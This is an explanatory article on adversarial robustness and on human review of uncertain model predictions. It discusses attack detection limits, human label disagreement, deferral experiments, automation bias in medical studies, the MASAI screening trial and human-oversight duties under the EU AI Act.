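### Detection is about as hard as classification

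Researchers have also built many detectors that look for signs of an attack other than low confidence. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that works against attacks of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks of size $\epsilon/2$, for any of the usual measures of size.

Take a system that either labels an input or rejects it. Suppose that it accepts a clean image $x$ with the correct label, and that it rejects every altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that it would otherwise get wrong. An attacker now moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, which produces an image $z$. The new classifier receives $z$ and works as follows:

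1. It searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the system accepts.
2. It returns the label of the first such image that it finds.

The search must find an image that the system accepts, because the system accepts $x$, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$. Any image in the search area is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$. The system rejects every error within that distance, so it correctly labels any image it accepts there. The new classifier therefore labels $z$ correctly.

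Nobody could run this classifier on real images, because there are far too many images to search, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector's claimed results imply a classifier far more robust than any known one, the claims are suspect. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. Their claims could still be correct, since a classifier that takes impossibly long to run might be more robust than any practical one, but it is more likely that stronger attacks would defeat the detectors.

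Sending predictions below a confidence threshold to a person is also a form of detection, so the theorem applies to it. Suppose someone claims that such a rule for ImageNet accepts correct predictions on 75% of clean images, and that no attack changing each pixel of those images by up to 8/255 can make it accept a wrong prediction. The claim implies that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at 4/255. The best of the eight ImageNet networks that Ledda and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 60% against attacks of that size.

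The results of Wu, Jang and colleagues pass the check. At a budget of 0.030, their threshold of 0.99 accepted 76.5% of the clean images, and the attacker could get an accepted error on 16.0%. Both conditions therefore held for at least 60.5% of the images, which implies a classifier that withstands attacks of size 0.015 on that share. The network already withstood PGD on 86% of the images at that budget without a threshold. This modest result is much easier to believe than a claim that a threshold catches nearly everything.

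The linear example shows where the factor of two comes from. The clean input is accepted only if the threshold $\tau$ on the logit gap is at most $m$. The smallest attack that gets an error accepted has size $(m+\tau)/L$, which is then at most $2m/L$, twice the distance to the boundary. This input is 2 from the boundary, so human review can protect it against attacks of size up to 4. Reaching that limit requires a threshold of 10, the input's own logit gap, which sends every clean input closer to the boundary to a person.

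## What human reviewers do with uncertain predictions

In the queue example, reviewers corrected 80% of the errors they saw and never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Proposals for sending predictions to people often don't test the reviewers. For example, *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (Sikar, Garcez and colleagues, 2024) sets a safety threshold for each class and evaluates it on the outputs of two networks. According to *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), most earlier work assumed that people label an input equally well whether or not they work alongside a model, but the paper's own experiment contradicts this. How well reviewers do also depends on why the model was uncertain.

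### Inputs that are hard for the model and inputs that are hard for everyone

A network can give two photographs the same small margin for different reasons. One may be a clear photograph of a cat in which an attacker has changed each pixel by a few brightness levels. The other may be so blurred that it could show a cat or a dog. A reviewer would almost certainly correct an error on the clear photograph, but might do little better than guess on the blurred one.

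Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people disagree when labelling images. They collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. The published dataset, CIFAR-10H, has a distribution of human labels for each image instead of a single label. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide, which makes people disagree more often.

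Networks trained in the usual way did not reproduce these distributions. Even when the best network and most people chose the same label, the network could be much more or less certain than the people. A small margin is therefore only a rough sign that people would find an image hard, and people may disagree about some images with large margins.

Adding reviewers helps much less when an image is ambiguous. Suppose that an image has two plausible labels and each reviewer independently picks the correct one with probability $q$. The majority of three reviewers is then right with probability

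$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

When three reviewers judge an input independently and each is right with probability $q$, a majority vote helps most if $q$ is high. For $q = 0.9$, the majority is right 97% of the time, so the two extra reviewers remove most of the errors. For $q = 0.6$, the majority is right only 65% of the time. If most people see the wrong class, with $q = 0.4$, the majority is right 35% of the time and does worse than a single reviewer.

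Peterson and colleagues also trained eight kinds of network on the human distributions. These networks were far less confident when wrong, and only slightly less confident when right, than the same networks trained on single labels, which makes it easier to set a review threshold that separates errors from correct predictions. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on images chosen to be unlike the training data. But a network that is uncertain about the same images as people will send reviewers the images on which people disagree. Reviewers may therefore see more of its errors but will probably correct a smaller share of them.

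### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Images altered to fool an ordinary network rarely mislead people who have enough time to look. A well-defended network's errors can be harder for people to correct, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, their best network classified 73.7% of the test images correctly, a record at the time, and misclassified the other 2,629.

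Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, then labelled those 2,629 images. Going by the published averages, the people were right about 64% of the time and GPT-4 44% of the time. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers recognised its original class, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 of the images invalid. In 39% of these, or about 280 images, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. The attack had made these images look like another class, rather than just making them confusing.

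If an attack turns a picture of one animal into a convincing picture of another, the new label is arguably correct. But it is still wrong for a system that needs to know what the camera photographed, and a reviewer who sees only the altered picture can't tell that it's wrong.

This is a problem for the argument that better defences make human review more effective. A better defence may remove the errors that people would have corrected easily, leaving a larger share of ambiguous ones. In the queue example, if reviewers corrected 64% of B's 60 queued errors instead of 80%, about 52 errors would remain in total rather than 42. The 64% is rough because it comes from three people who knew the project well. Bartoldson and colleagues caution that it does not show how people would perform against an attack aimed at them.

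A reviewer can help without knowing the right class. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that one published attack on handwritten digits left visible artefacts. (This Miller is not the one who studied training nodes in graphs.) People could not always tell which digit the image showed, but someone monitoring the system would have found the image suspicious. Reviewers can act on that suspicion only if the review process lets them reject an input instead of making them choose a class.

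### Judging a node in an altered graph

Wu and colleagues made their remark about manual checks in a study of citation networks, where attacks are harder to see than in pictures. Papers often cite work from other fields, so a link to an unrelated paper may look ordinary. The Nettack attack also keeps the distribution of links per paper close to the original.

Suppose a paper has three genuine neighbours on its own topic, and an attacker uses a budget of five to link it to five papers on another topic. Most of its neighbours are now on the wrong topic, so a reviewer who judges the paper by them may well repeat the network's error. If the attacker instead adds links to the paper's neighbours, the paper's own links stay the same, and the reviewer would have to look two steps away to find them. For a paper with ten neighbours that each have ten other links, that means checking 110 links.

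Reviewers may do better if they ignore the graph. If the attacker has changed only links, the title and abstract still show what the paper is about, and its reference list shows which citations are real, so review could be very effective.

A reviewer checking an account in a payment network may have no independent evidence. If the transactions are the main evidence of fraud and the attacker can create transactions, the reviewer and the classifier both rely on the same altered record. Comparing the account with its neighbours might expose crude false links, as the filter of Wu and colleagues did. But an attacker who chooses similar neighbours to get past the filter also makes the links look more plausible to a person.

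### Showing reviewers the model's answer

Bondi and colleagues studied a system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Movement triggers the cameras, and about seven in ten pictures are empty. The model scores each picture, and the system defers to a person when the score is within a certain interval. The team tried different limits for the interval and chose a pair that made the combined decisions of the model and past human labellers accurate while the system deferred only 1% of pictures.

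The system used past labels to learn when people were more reliable than the model. It deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 test pictures to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures the system kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Bondi and colleagues estimated that people would need at most about 3 hours a month to review the deferred pictures, compared with 302 hours to check every picture.

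The past labellers had not known about the model, so the team tested whether knowing about it would change people's answers. They recruited 198 people online, and each judged 80 deferred pictures, half of which the model had got wrong. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four kinds of message.

| Message shown with the picture | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
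| The model's answer | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures were calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues published.) People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its answer. The team suspects that people expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but this is untested.

Seeing only the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the model had got right. On pictures it had got wrong, seeing the answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people already agreeing with the model on most of the pictures it got right, which left less room for its answer to improve their accuracy.

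Half the pictures in the experiment were model errors, but many queues contain fewer. If the model is right on a share $s$ of the queue and both effects stay the same size, showing its answer changes people's accuracy by

$$5.1s - 8.7(1-s)$$

percentage points. This is positive when $s$ is above 0.63. Showing the answer could therefore raise overall accuracy in B's queue, where 69% of the predictions were right. But people would still catch fewer of the model's errors, and the purpose of the queue is to catch them.

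Even when people did not see the model's answer, they were right on only 50.5% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with 66.3% of those it got right, so people and the model tended to fail on the same pictures. Past labellers were right about 96% of the time, but that figure covers all kinds of pictures, so it is a poor guide to how people would do on the hardest 1%.

The participants were not experts, which may explain some of their errors. Two people who worked with the Serengeti data also took the test, and both did better when they knew that the model had deferred, though other effects differed between them. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern to hold for every task.

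A later medical system, CoDoC, also learns from past cases when to rely on a model and when to rely on a clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the usual procedure in a British breast-screening programme, in which two people read each examination and a third settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while missing the same share of cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The comparison used decisions clinicians had already made, so it does not show how they would behave if they knew which cases the system had sent them.

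### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments that measured it in doctors. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct grades from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

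These effects are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the suggestions were simulated, nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, and no patient's care depended on the answers. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or a machine, so the problem may be how people use advice in general rather than how they use machines.

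A system can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a person who checks confident predictions as an extra safeguard may find fewer errors than the same person working alone.

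Training does not necessarily prevent this. In a trial with 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, some received a language model's suggestions that had been altered to include serious errors in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

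Reliance on AI might also weaken the skills that reviewers need when the AI is wrong. Before four Polish centres introduced an AI system, experienced doctors there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell to 22.4%. The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients could also explain the fall.

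As Sánchez points out, the evidence of harm comes mainly from small or artificial studies, while large randomised trials have found that AI helps doctors detect cancers and adenomas. One of those trials used an AI score to decide how many people should read each mammogram.

### A score that decides how many people look

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported or standard screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the AI system gave each examination in the AI-supported group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

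The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images without help and then saw marks on any suspicious areas. The trial team also told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reported the final results, after follow-up for interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

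| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were cleared, was the same in both groups. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The upper limit of that interval met the trial's requirement that AI should not increase the rate by more than 20%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or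 how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that a score can usefully direct human attention, but it did not test a margin. A score of 10 identifies the cases most likely to be cancer, not those where the prediction is least certain. The queue is therefore more like the queue of comments ranked by toxicity than the one ranked by uncertainty.

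In breast screening, ranking by risk and ranking by uncertainty may give fairly similar orders because cancer is so rare. Earlier studies of the same AI version found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers among examinations with a score of 10, the highest score. If that also held in MASAI, about one in 18 women with that score had a cancer that screening found. When the probability of cancer is below one half, a higher probability also means a smaller margin between "cancer" and "no cancer". The two orders would therefore be the same for most women, although they could differ for the few at very high risk.

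MASAI also had a person read every examination, so the system accepted no prediction without review. If a cancer got a misleadingly low score, one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two. The trial involved no attacks on the system. If someone lowered a score from 10 to 9, a radiologist would still read the mammogram, but would see a less alarming score and might search less carefully, as the British experiment suggests.

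The trial changed the number of readers, the marks on the images and the information about risk at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Extra human reading would not find every remaining cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists look again at the screening mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%), even in hindsight.

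### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the circumstances, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

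For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border, migration and asylum uses are exempt from this requirement. The two checks help most if the second person does not simply defer to the first.

These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

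Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could warn reviewers about automation bias and let them overrule the model, but reviewers might still miss most of its errors. The trial of doctors who had taken an AI course suggests that awareness alone may not be enough, so a provider would have to measure how often reviewers correct the model and how often they overrule it when it is right.

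### When review improves on the model alone

More time helps a reviewer only if the input still contains the information they need. Bartoldson and colleagues note that even with extra time, people may not identify the original class of images made to fool a robust network.

When an attacker may have altered an image, a reviewer needs evidence that the attacker could not change, such as the original file or another photograph of the same object. In a citation network, the text of the paper being classified may be enough. A second reviewer who sees only the same altered input helps much less, especially if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

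Review also needs enough errors in the queue to make up for the right answers that reviewers spoil. If errors make up a share $e$ of the queue, and $c$ and $h$ are again the shares of errors corrected and right answers spoiled, review reduces the total number of errors only when $ce > h(1-e)$, or

$$e > \frac{h}{c+h}$$

In an experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people who did not see the model's answer corrected 50.5% of its errors and replaced 33.7% of its right answers with wrong ones. At those rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the model is wrong on more than 40% of the queue. It was wrong on only 31% of B's queue, so reviewers would correct about 30 errors and introduce about 45, raising the total from the model's 90 to 105.

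Better reviewers can help even when a much smaller share of the queue is wrong. If they correct 64% of errors and wrongly change 5% of correct predictions, they break even when about 7% of the queue is wrong. But when attacks were ten times rarer, only six of the roughly 155 predictions in B's queue were wrong, or 4%, so even these reviewers would add more errors than they removed.

Overruling the model only when two reviewers agree can protect right answers. If the reviewers' judgements were independent, the rates from the Serengeti experiment would fall to 25.5% for correcting errors and 11.4% for spoiling right answers. The break-even share would drop from 40% to 31%, but this would take twice as many reviews. In practice, several people often misjudge the same pictures, so two reviewers would agree on a wrong answer more often than this calculation assumes.
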